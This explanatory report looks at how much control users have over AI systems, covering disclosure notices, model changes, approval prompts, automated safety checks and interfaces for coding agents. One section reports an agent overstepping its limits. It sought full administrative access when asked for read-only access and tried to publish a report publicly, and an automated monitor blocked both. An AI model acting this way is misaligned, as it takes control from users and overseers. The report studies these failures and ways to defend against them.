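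Text models change in a similar way. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, it moved existing conversations to newer models by default. OpenAI acknowledges in *What to expect when models change* that even subtle changes in a model's responses can affect people's work. Someone who has spent months learning which of a model's answers to double-check may have to learn this again, even if the new model is better on average.

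A company could give users more control without keeping old models forever. It could offer the old and new models side by side for a while, so that people can try their usual tasks on each before the old one disappears.

### What if the operator changes?

People see most of these notices before a conversation starts, if at all. *Perceived Agency During Agent-Avatar Control Transitions in Virtual Reality* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an initial notice stops being true.

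In one study, 24 people interviewed a virtual woman in a virtual meeting room. Each person did four interviews with the same five questions, such as what she was good at. Before each interview, an experimenter told them whether a human or a computer would control her. This was always true at the start, but in two of the interviews control secretly changed between the second and third answers.

The "computer" was a set of recordings of an experimenter's speech and movements, which she started by pressing buttons. The "human" was the same experimenter following the same scripts live.

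Participants then rated whether the virtual woman had seemed more controlled by a computer program or a real human. Their ratings followed what they had heard at the start. They leaned more toward "human" when the interview had begun with a human than when it had begun with a computer, whether or not control had changed.

Participants later watched videos of their interviews and used a slider to show who they thought was in control at each moment. By then they knew that control might have changed. In the two interviews where it had, they still placed the slider nearer to "real human" for the final recorded answers than for the final live ones (p = 0.044). The slider did not move significantly after the change in either interview.

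How much participants liked the virtual woman depended more on how she actually behaved. Those told to expect a computer liked her more if a live human took over than if the recordings continued (p = 0.023). Those told to expect a human liked her less if recordings took over (p = 0.017). The change affected how participants felt about her even though they did not identify it.

Participants' comments help explain this. Some took smooth movement as a sign of a human, but one thought the movement was so smooth that it seemed like a computer's. One participant believed a real person was answering and so interpreted delays as thinking. Another assumed there could be only one controller in each interview.

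Sticking to the original belief may have been reasonable. Suppose someone is 95% sure, or 19 to 1, that a computer is in control because an experimenter told her so. She then hears three answers, each 1.5 times as likely to come from a live human as from a recording. Her odds should fall to 19/1.5³, or about 5.6 to 1, which still makes her about 85% sure. To recognize that a human was answering, she would need stronger evidence or a reason to suspect a change.

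#### How far does this result go?

The experiment was small and scripted, and the recordings closely resembled the live performance. People might more easily notice a switch to software that answers in a different style, or a switch during a conversation where they can ask their own questions. The average questionnaire responses did shift slightly towards the new controller. With only 24 participants, the lack of a significant change doesn't show that nobody revised their beliefs.

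The first two answers also matched the notice, so Zhang and colleagues can't say whether people were holding on to what the experimenter had told them or to their own first impression. The questionnaire asked for overall ratings of each interview, so even someone who had spotted the change might have given a score near the middle.

The result is still a good reason not to rely on a single notice. People may keep trusting a notice after it stops being true, especially if nobody has told them that this can happen. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were more willing to disclose information to a virtual interviewer when they believed a computer was controlling it. If a human took over such a conversation unannounced, people might tell a stranger something they had meant to tell only a machine.

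A better test would tell only some participants about the change when it happens, then ask all of them a question whose answer they might not want a stranger to hear. If those who were told said less, the announcement would have affected what they chose to reveal as well as what they believed.

### Does it help to announce what a system will do?

*Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies* (2018), by Kevin Le Goff and colleagues, reports two experiments in which people supervised an automated aircraft while messages told them what the system was about to do. The messages made them more willing to accept the system and improved their performance. Le Goff and colleagues concluded that such messages could help people who supervise machines keep a strong sense of control.

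Better performance suggests that the messages did more than make people comfortable, but supervisors can also perform better just by accepting more of a good machine's choices. Suppose an autopilot makes the right choice in 90 cases out of 100, and a supervisor's veto always turns a wrong choice right and a right choice wrong.

| Share of choices she accepts, right or wrong | Right choices accepted | Wrong choices vetoed | Good results in 100 cases | Wrong choices accepted |
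|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 72 | 2 | 74 | 8 |
| 95% | 85.5 | 0.5 | 86 | 9.5 |

The supervisor's results improve even though she lets more mistakes through. Researchers could use signal detection theory to distinguish better judgement from this greater readiness to accept. A message also has to arrive early enough for her to stop the action. A later message may help her next time, but it gives her no control over what has already happened.

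Feeling in control is an even less reliable sign that disclosure has worked. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a review of how people interact with automated systems, describes an experiment with subliminal primes, cues too faint or brief to notice consciously. Cues that matched people's responses were associated with a stronger feeling of control but did not make them respond faster.

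The review describes another experiment in which people reported more control when an action had the effect they expected. When the effect was unexpected, they reported more control if a matching cue had made the action easier to choose. Hidden guidance can therefore make people feel more in control when a surprising result should make them doubt that they are.

*The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control* links a system's reliability to both how much control operators feel they have and their acceptance of the system. If a company adds explanations while making its software more reliable, it can't tell from users' satisfaction which change helped.

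### Is it ever better not to tell users?

Designers sometimes deceive users in ways meant to benefit the user as well as the developer, which Adar, Tan and Teevan (2013) call benevolent deception in *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction*. They argue that researchers have concentrated on preventing malicious deception and ignored cases where deception helps. They contrast their argument with the German designer Dieter Rams's principle that good design is honest. Pacific Standard's *How Should We Program Computers to Deceive?* quotes another part of that principle, that a good product doesn't manipulate people with promises it can't keep.

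In a well-known example, an American telephone exchange from the 1960s responded to certain faults by connecting the caller to a wrong number instead of reporting an error. The caller assumed that she had misdialled, hung up and tried again. If the second call went through, the deception had delayed her by a few seconds and spared her a confusing message. It also protected the company's reputation.

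Here the deception made people more comfortable without making their decisions worse, because redialling was the right response anyway. But that holds only while faults are rare. A caller whose line failed every day would keep assuming she had misdialled when she ought to report the fault. A placebo control has the same weakness, because someone who believes a button works has no reason to look for a working one.

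The definition also leaves the developer to judge what benefits the user. One way to check that judgement is to ask whether users would still benefit if they knew what the system was doing. Redirected walking often passes this test, since it can still work when people know about it. The telephone exchange fails because a caller who knew about the trick would no longer assume she had misdialled.

GPT-Live's small talk while another model works would probably pass as well. A listener can know the phrases fill a pause and still find the conversation easier to follow. A voice that said it was checking a source when no search was taking place would be different, because the listener might then trust the answer more than she should.

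### What must companies disclose?

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act mainly requires companies to disclose that AI is involved. When a system interacts directly with people, its provider must design it so that they know they are dealing with AI by the first interaction at the latest, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Providers must also mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect it. The EU adopted the Act in 2024 and set Article 50 to apply from August 2, 2026.

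An audio watermark that only software can read helps people who come across a recording later, but callers learn nothing from it during the call. OpenAI added one, SynthID, to supported GPT-Live audio on July 31, 2026, along with a tool for checking it.

Article 50 does not require a company to say which model is answering, whether a filter has changed an answer or why a call has ended. Its rule on timing also permits a one-off notice like the one Zhang's participants received. If software takes over from a person during a call, the natural reading is that the caller's first interaction with AI begins at that point, so the company has to tell her then. Article 50 does not require anyone to tell her when a person takes over from software.

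China's rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 required providers to tell users clearly that they were talking to AI, remind them to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and give users of emotional companionship services an easy way to leave. Repeated reminders suit long conversations better than a single notice at the start, which people may forget or stop thinking about. But like the notice in Article 50, a reminder that users are talking to AI does not tell them what a filter has removed.

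An older EU law is more useful to someone who dislikes a replacement model. Under the 2019 directive on digital content and services, a company can change a continuing service beyond what is needed to keep it working as promised only if its contract gives a valid reason and it informs the customer. If the change makes the service worse for the customer in more than a minor way, she can cancel free of charge within 30 days, unless the company lets her keep the old version at no extra cost.

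## Do the findings apply to AI agents that act for the user?

Knowing which model or filter shaped an answer helps a user decide whether to trust it. An *AI agent* carries out an instruction by taking steps of its own, such as searching, editing files, sending messages or paying for things. Users need more than that knowledge when they use an agent, because it may already have taken a step before they hear about it.

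Some of the laboratory findings should apply to agents, especially those about how people judge their influence by results. Findings that depend on immediate feedback from the body mostly shouldn't. The user's actual control depends on which steps she can see, stop and undo, and on whether the agent follows her instructions.

### What changes when software chooses the steps?

Suppose a woman tells an agent to book a hotel near her conference and let her team know. The agent compares hotels, picks a room, pays, and emails her team. Her instruction gives her a lot of control over whether she has a room, because it makes that outcome almost certain, so ΔP is close to 1. But she didn't mention cancellation terms, so she has almost no control over whether she can get her money back.

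Agents also take much longer to produce a result than a key press does. In most of the binding experiments, the effect followed the key press within a second. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, typically works for about 45 seconds before it stops, according to jc-aiwiki, an unofficial summary of a study Anthropic published in February 2026. In the real coding sessions analysed in *SWE-chat* (2026), about one turn in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more.

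The brain can't match a movement against its expected sensations after a delay like that, so we can learn little about agents from the limits for redirected walking, shifted hands and swapped words. The difference in binding between tapping skin and pressing a key could at most affect how it feels to give the instruction.

People's habit of judging control by success is more likely to carry over to agents. Wen and colleagues found that people relied more on the result to judge their control when a delay kept them from matching key presses to turns. Someone who gets a good report from an agent after ten minutes has even less evidence about what her instructions contributed.

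### Telling a computer what to do

Didion and colleagues tested a very simple form of delegation in two online experiments. Participants pressed a key, a synthetic voice announced a direction, and an object on the screen moved that way.

In the first experiment, with 35 people analysed, participants either chose a direction with an arrow key or pressed the space bar to let the computer choose. The key press produced a beep, the computer responded to the beep by saying "up", "down", "left" or "right", and a square then moved. In different trials, participants estimated the gap between the key press and the beep, between the beep and the voice, or between the voice and the movement. They underestimated the first gap, judged the second about correctly, and overestimated the third. Choosing the direction made no significant difference.

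The second experiment, which analysed data from 47 people, removed the beep and gave the task a purpose. The object was now a ghost-like character that won or lost ten points by moving left or right.

| Gap | Average error in the estimate | p |
|---|---|---|
| Key press to the computer's spoken command | −41.9 ms | 0.006 |
| Spoken command to the character's movement | +30.6 ms | 0.059 |

Participants also rated, from 0 to 4, how much they had caused the character to move. They gave mostly high ratings when they had chosen the direction and mostly low ones when they had pressed the space bar. Didion and colleagues conclude that people felt agency over the computer's response but not over the final outcome, even though they judged that they had caused the outcome when they could choose it.

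The judgements are the more convincing part of the evidence. With the arrow keys, people moved the character towards the points in 99% of trials, while with the space bar its direction was down to chance. Their ratings therefore followed functional control. Success alone can't explain the pattern, because people who pressed the space bar gave low ratings even when the character won points.

The character didn't move until participants pressed something, so in one sense they caused every movement. But they seem to have taken the question to be about the direction of movement. People who use agents may likewise feel that they caused only the parts of a result they specified.

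The binding result is harder to interpret because the second gap began when the computer spoke, not when the participant pressed a key. Nobody estimated the whole gap from the key press to the movement.

A figure of zero also doesn't necessarily mean there was no binding. People's errors depended on the length of the gap, so the researchers used a regression to remove that influence and analysed what was left. In an ordinary regression, the remaining errors average zero across all the data, so if they fall below zero for one of two gaps, they must rise above zero for the other. The figures therefore show that the second gap seemed longer relative to the first, but not that it produced no binding. Didion and colleagues report that the uncorrected errors followed a similar pattern, but those would also need a baseline, such as trials in which the computer spoke and the character moved without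 any key press.

Even with a better zero point, a nonsignificant result is weak evidence that people felt nothing. The task was also trivial, as Didion and colleagues acknowledge. Reactions to moving a ghost for ten points don't show how someone would feel about an agent that had emailed her employer.

Binding may also be a poor measure of delegation. In *Intentional Binding Is Driven by the Mere Presence of an Action*, Desantis, Hughes and Waszak (2012) found that binding did not change when people could predict which effect their action would have. That fits Didion's finding that the arrow keys and the space bar produced similar binding. But when a user delegates a task, the important question is whether she or the computer chose the result.

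### Giving orders to people

Didion's first experiment adapted one with human pairs from *Action and perception in social contexts* (Pfister, Obhi and colleagues, 2014). In the original experiment, a "leader" pressed a key whenever they liked, which produced a tone 100 to 600 milliseconds later. A "follower" pressed another key as quickly as possible after hearing the tone. Leaders judged both the gap before the tone and the gap before the follower's response to be shorter than followers did. This suggests that leaders felt some agency over what the follower did.

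In a second experiment, with 23 people analysed, the follower's key press produced another tone. Leaders and followers did not differ significantly in their estimates of the gap between that key press and the tone, and neither group showed signs of binding. Pfister and colleagues suggest that the final tone may have come too long after the leader's action, or that too many events came in between.

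Those explanations could account for the lack of binding in the leaders, but the followers showed none either, even though they had pressed the key that caused the tone. If the measure missed the agency of the person who pressed the key, we can't learn much from it about the agency of the person who gave the signal.

*Only giving orders?* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018) gave people much more serious choices. Women in groups of three took turns as commander, agent and "victim". The agent pressed one of two keys, one of which gave the victim a painful electric shock. Each shock earned the agent five cents, and the commander too if she had ordered it. In one condition the agent chose freely while the commander watched, and in the other she followed the commander's orders. A tone followed every key press, and both women estimated the delay between the two. The table gives results for the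 35 people analysed in the first experiment.

| Role | Who chose | Estimated delay | Rated responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent acting freely | Agent | 437 ms | 89% |
| Agent following orders | Commander | 487 ms | 41% |
| Commander giving orders | Commander | 477 ms | 81.5% |
| Commander watching | Agent | 475 ms | – |

Commanders' estimates were almost the same whether they gave the orders or only watched. But they rated themselves nearly as responsible when giving orders as when pressing the key freely, and the difference was not significant. They also chose slightly more shocks as commanders (31.6 out of 60) than as free agents (29.2 out of 60, p = 0.044).

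The free agents gave shorter estimates than the commanders, but they also moved a finger, so the 40-millisecond difference may reflect moving rather than deciding. A later study, *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary?*, found that people who gave orders and people who only passed them on differed in how responsible they felt, but not in their interval estimates. The study had no condition in which people acted for themselves, so it can't show whether both groups felt little agency or a lot.

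Didion's second gap, Pfister's last gap and the gaps that Caspar's commanders estimated all began when someone or something else acted, so it is unsafe to conclude from them that delegating removes the feeling of control over the outcome. The ratings are easier to interpret, and they suggest that people who decide what happens accept much of the responsibility for it, even when they don't carry it out themselves.

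### Who decides how a robot behaves?

In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked 21 young adults to imagine using four versions of a household robot. Participants watched a video of a robot working in homes, read a description of each version and rated how much agency they would have. The averages below, on a scale from 1 to 5, are predictions from the researchers' statistical model.

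| Robot | Predicted sense of agency |
|---|---|
| The user steers it remotely | 3.4 |
| It learns from the user's demonstrations | 2.5 |
| It makes its own decisions, using the manufacturer's program | 1.5 |
| A professional steers it remotely | 1.4 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that involving a third party (a manufacturer or a remote operator) lowers people's sense of agency more than letting the robot act by itself. They argue that an owner can therefore still feel in control of a robot that works alone, if she has taught it what to do.

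But in the description of the taught robot, the user could also take over with a controller if she didn't like what it was doing. The description of the autonomous robot didn't include a controller, so the extra point may have come from that rather than the teaching.

The ratings were also hypothetical, and they were about control and decision-making, which the descriptions had largely specified. Participants' preferences are more informative. Most were happy for a robot to water plants or fetch the mail on its own, but participants overwhelmingly wanted to steer it themselves when it had to fetch medicine or prepare a snack for a child with allergies.

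Someone at work might want to stop the robot as well as steer it. Survey participants were told that they could turn off any of the four robots only by flipping a switch on the robot itself.

### How many steps can the user reach?

In an invented example, a talking agent takes 20 steps to organize a trip, too quickly for the user to interrupt. It describes 4 of the steps before taking them, and the user can undo 10 of the other 16 afterwards. She has no control over the remaining 6, however natural the conversation is.

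Suppose the same agent instead uses a plain screen, where it lists all 20 steps before starting and lets her remove any of them. The list gives her more functional control, but the talking agent could send the same list to her phone.

Real agents already differ in this way without being especially lifelike. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) describes two, Manus and Operator, that can search the web and operate a computer. Manus summarizes its planned steps, shows its screen and keeps a detailed log of what it does. Operator has a more minimal interface, which shows a pulsing circle while it processes a request. Both have a "Take Over" button that lets the user control the agent's computer directly.

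*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) gives examples of other systems that let people edit a plan before the agent carries it out. Developers could build such controls into very capable agents too. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how independently an agent works, however capable it is.

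### Is approval control if people approve nearly everything?

Coding agents often ask for permission before running a command or changing a file, which gives the user a chance to stop the action. Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

That figure alone doesn't show they are careless, because if 98% of the requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would also approve 98% of them. Approval gives people control over dangerous steps only if they reject those steps more often than safe ones.

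Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers, whom a research company recruited for a coding study. Partway through each session, testers saw a clearly dangerous command in place of one request, though the command never ran. They rejected it 13.6% of the time overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Claude Code's users reject 3% of requests in ordinary work. The two groups are different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that late in a session people hardly distinguish dangerous commands from safe ones.

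The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic also had a reason to emphasize the weakness of human review, because it was introducing an automated replacement.

Independent evidence supports the same conclusion. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The rate was not significantly lower among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code (61%) than among the others (67%). Careful code review may miss actions the agent took along the way, such as reading a password file, because they leave no trace in the code.

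Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey can't show what caused the difference, and approving a familiar, harmless action without much thought may be sensible.

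Rejecting a command at the permission request stops it, so the request isn't a placebo control. But a user who has approved 50 harmless requests is unlikely to reject the next one.

This also limits the value of the 20-step list. Suppose that exactly one step is wrong, and that it is equally likely to be any of the 20. When the agent describes 4 steps in conversation, the user catches 90% of errors in them, though she couldn't undo those steps later. She also notices and reverses 80% of errors in the 10 steps she can undo. Her chance of preventing or repairing the error is:

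(4 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.8) / 20 = 0.58

With the full list, suppose she catches a share *r* of errors in advance and can still undo the same 10 steps. Her chance is then:

[20*r* + 10(1 − *r*) × 0.8] / 20 = 0.40 + 0.60*r*

If she reads carefully and catches 60% of errors, this comes to 76%. If she catches only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, it falls to 48%, which is worse than with the conversation. Under these assumptions, the list helps only if she catches more than 30% of its errors.

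### Watching instead of approving

Experienced users may approve less carefully because they have found a better way to supervise. The Decoder reports that in Anthropic's February study, new users of Claude Code let it run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions. According to jc-aiwiki's summary, the share rises above 40% among experienced users, but their interruption rate also rises, from 5% to about 9%. They may let the agent work while they watch, and step in when something looks wrong. In Wu's survey, 57% of developers said they supervise agents this way.

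It's a reasonable way to work, because someone who watches an agent can notice that it has misunderstood the whole task even when each command looks harmless. Wu's developers most often said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%), chosen a poor or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

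But more interruptions don't necessarily mean closer supervision. A user who approves each command can reject the ones she objects to. If she turns approval off, she has to interrupt the agent instead, so some of the increase may be objections that would otherwise have been rejections. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, where more goes wrong. Wu and colleagues suggest testing whether people who watch and interrupt look less closely at approval requests, but their survey didn't test this directly.

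Another reason for caution is that how often users object to an agent's work is a poor measure of how well they supervise it. In the session logs behind *SWE-chat*, users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of cases and pushed back after about 46% of prompts. Both rates were similar across ways of working, including "vibe coding", in which people rely on the agent to write all of the code. Yet vibe coding introduced 0.47 security weaknesses per thousand lines, compared with 0.15 when people and the agent wrote code together. Different kinds of projects could explain some of that gap.

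Watching an agent also helps only if the user has time to react, and an agent can delete a folder faster than anyone can press a stop button. Objecting after the agent has finished helps only to the extent that the user can undo what it did.

### Previews, undo and deliberate friction

Didion and colleagues recommend *friction* but did not test it. Friction means slowing people down so that they think about what they are asking a computer to do. Permission requests are already a form of friction, and users click through most of them.

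Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its permission requests. A user can compare a plan with what she had in mind, but she may not be able to judge from a single technical command where the work is heading. Plans may also be rarer, so people have less chance to get used to approving them. A rejected plan wasn't necessarily bad, since the user may only have wanted to improve it. Still, pausing once over a real choice seems more useful than pausing 50 times over routine commands. In a survey of 21 experienced users reported in *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones.

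Previews can make the choice more concrete. In Wu's survey, developers who inspected diffs, which show code changes line by line, less often approved several kinds of risky action without close review. These developers may be more careful in general, but Wu and colleagues suggest that diffs also give them something specific to check, and recommend that agents show which files and resources an action will affect before taking it.

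Undo can help even people who didn't read the preview. If 3 of the 6 unreachable steps in the invented example are emails, the agent could hold them for ten minutes before sending. The user could then cancel them, and only 3 steps would remain beyond her reach. Undo can't make every step safe. If an agent has sent a password to a stranger, the stranger will still have it after the user deletes the message from her own account.

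The developers in Wu's study wanted all of these protections. When the researchers asked what would persuade them to give agents more freedom, they mentioned more reliable work in 66% of their answers. But in 59%, they asked for limits on what the agent could do, a clearer view of its actions or a way to reverse them.

Didion and colleagues want friction to help people take responsibility for what computers do on their instructions. But friction such as a confirmation box can also make someone responsible for a result without giving her a realistic chance to change it. In Wu's survey, 46% of developers already worried about being held responsible for code they didn't fully understand or no longer felt was theirs.

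### When an agent exceeds its instructions

Previews and undo buttons don't determine what an agent tries to do. Anthropic describes a case in which someone asked Claude for read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. In another case, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An automated check stopped both actions.

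The user would have lost some control with each request, whether she typed it or spoke it to a lifelike avatar. The interface affects whether she finds out in time. A log might show the administrative role, while a voice that says only "Access is ready" would leave it out. But a model that keeps to its instructions gives her more control whatever the interface.

Anthropic now uses the automated check, called auto mode, by default for many Claude Code users. It lets apparently safe actions proceed and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the testers. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. People chose their own mode, though,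 and a model graded the harm, so auto mode may not account for the whole difference.

Such a check can make an agent's actions match the user's wishes more often while leaving her fewer decisions. It also gives the developer more say over what counts as dangerous, although users can add their own rules or return to manual approval. If Claude Code can't make progress after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking the user for approval. She then has to judge the cases that were hardest for the software, perhaps after an hour without judging any. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

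### Has anyone tested realism and control together?

A search for this report's subject turned up no experiment that made an AI agent's interface more or less lifelike and measured how much control users had over its actions. Several recent studies come close:

- *Whale You Go Green?* (2026) compared a talking avatar with a text chatbot, but measured environmental attitudes and behavioural tendencies.
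- *Future You* (2025) compared text, voice and an animated face for conversations with an AI version of the user's older self. It measured how connected people felt to their future selves.
- *Who Explains Privacy Policies to Me?* (2026) compared an avatar with a text assistant in virtual reality. Some users liked not having to read, while others felt uncomfortable talking to the avatar.

In all three, the AI talked but did not carry out a task that users might need to stop or undo.

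Some of the equipment for a better experiment exists. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (2026) describes a tool that adds an avatar to a commercial voice assistant without changing its voice or answers. Researchers could connect a similar tool to an agent that acts for the user, and count how many unwanted steps users stop or reverse with and without the avatar.

Researchers might start with systems whose lifelike features could hide a change to what the user says. A prototype called ProxyMe, described in *Is it Me?* (2026), listens to a user in virtual reality, rewords her argument and has her avatar speak the new version in a copy of her voice. In the experiments on borrowed speech, people sometimes accepted words they had not said as their own. A ProxyMe user might also accept an argument she would not have made. Its designers suggest that future versions could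 let users control the rewording as they talk. Showing her the new sentence before the avatar speaks would let her reject it, but each pause to read would make the conversation less natural.
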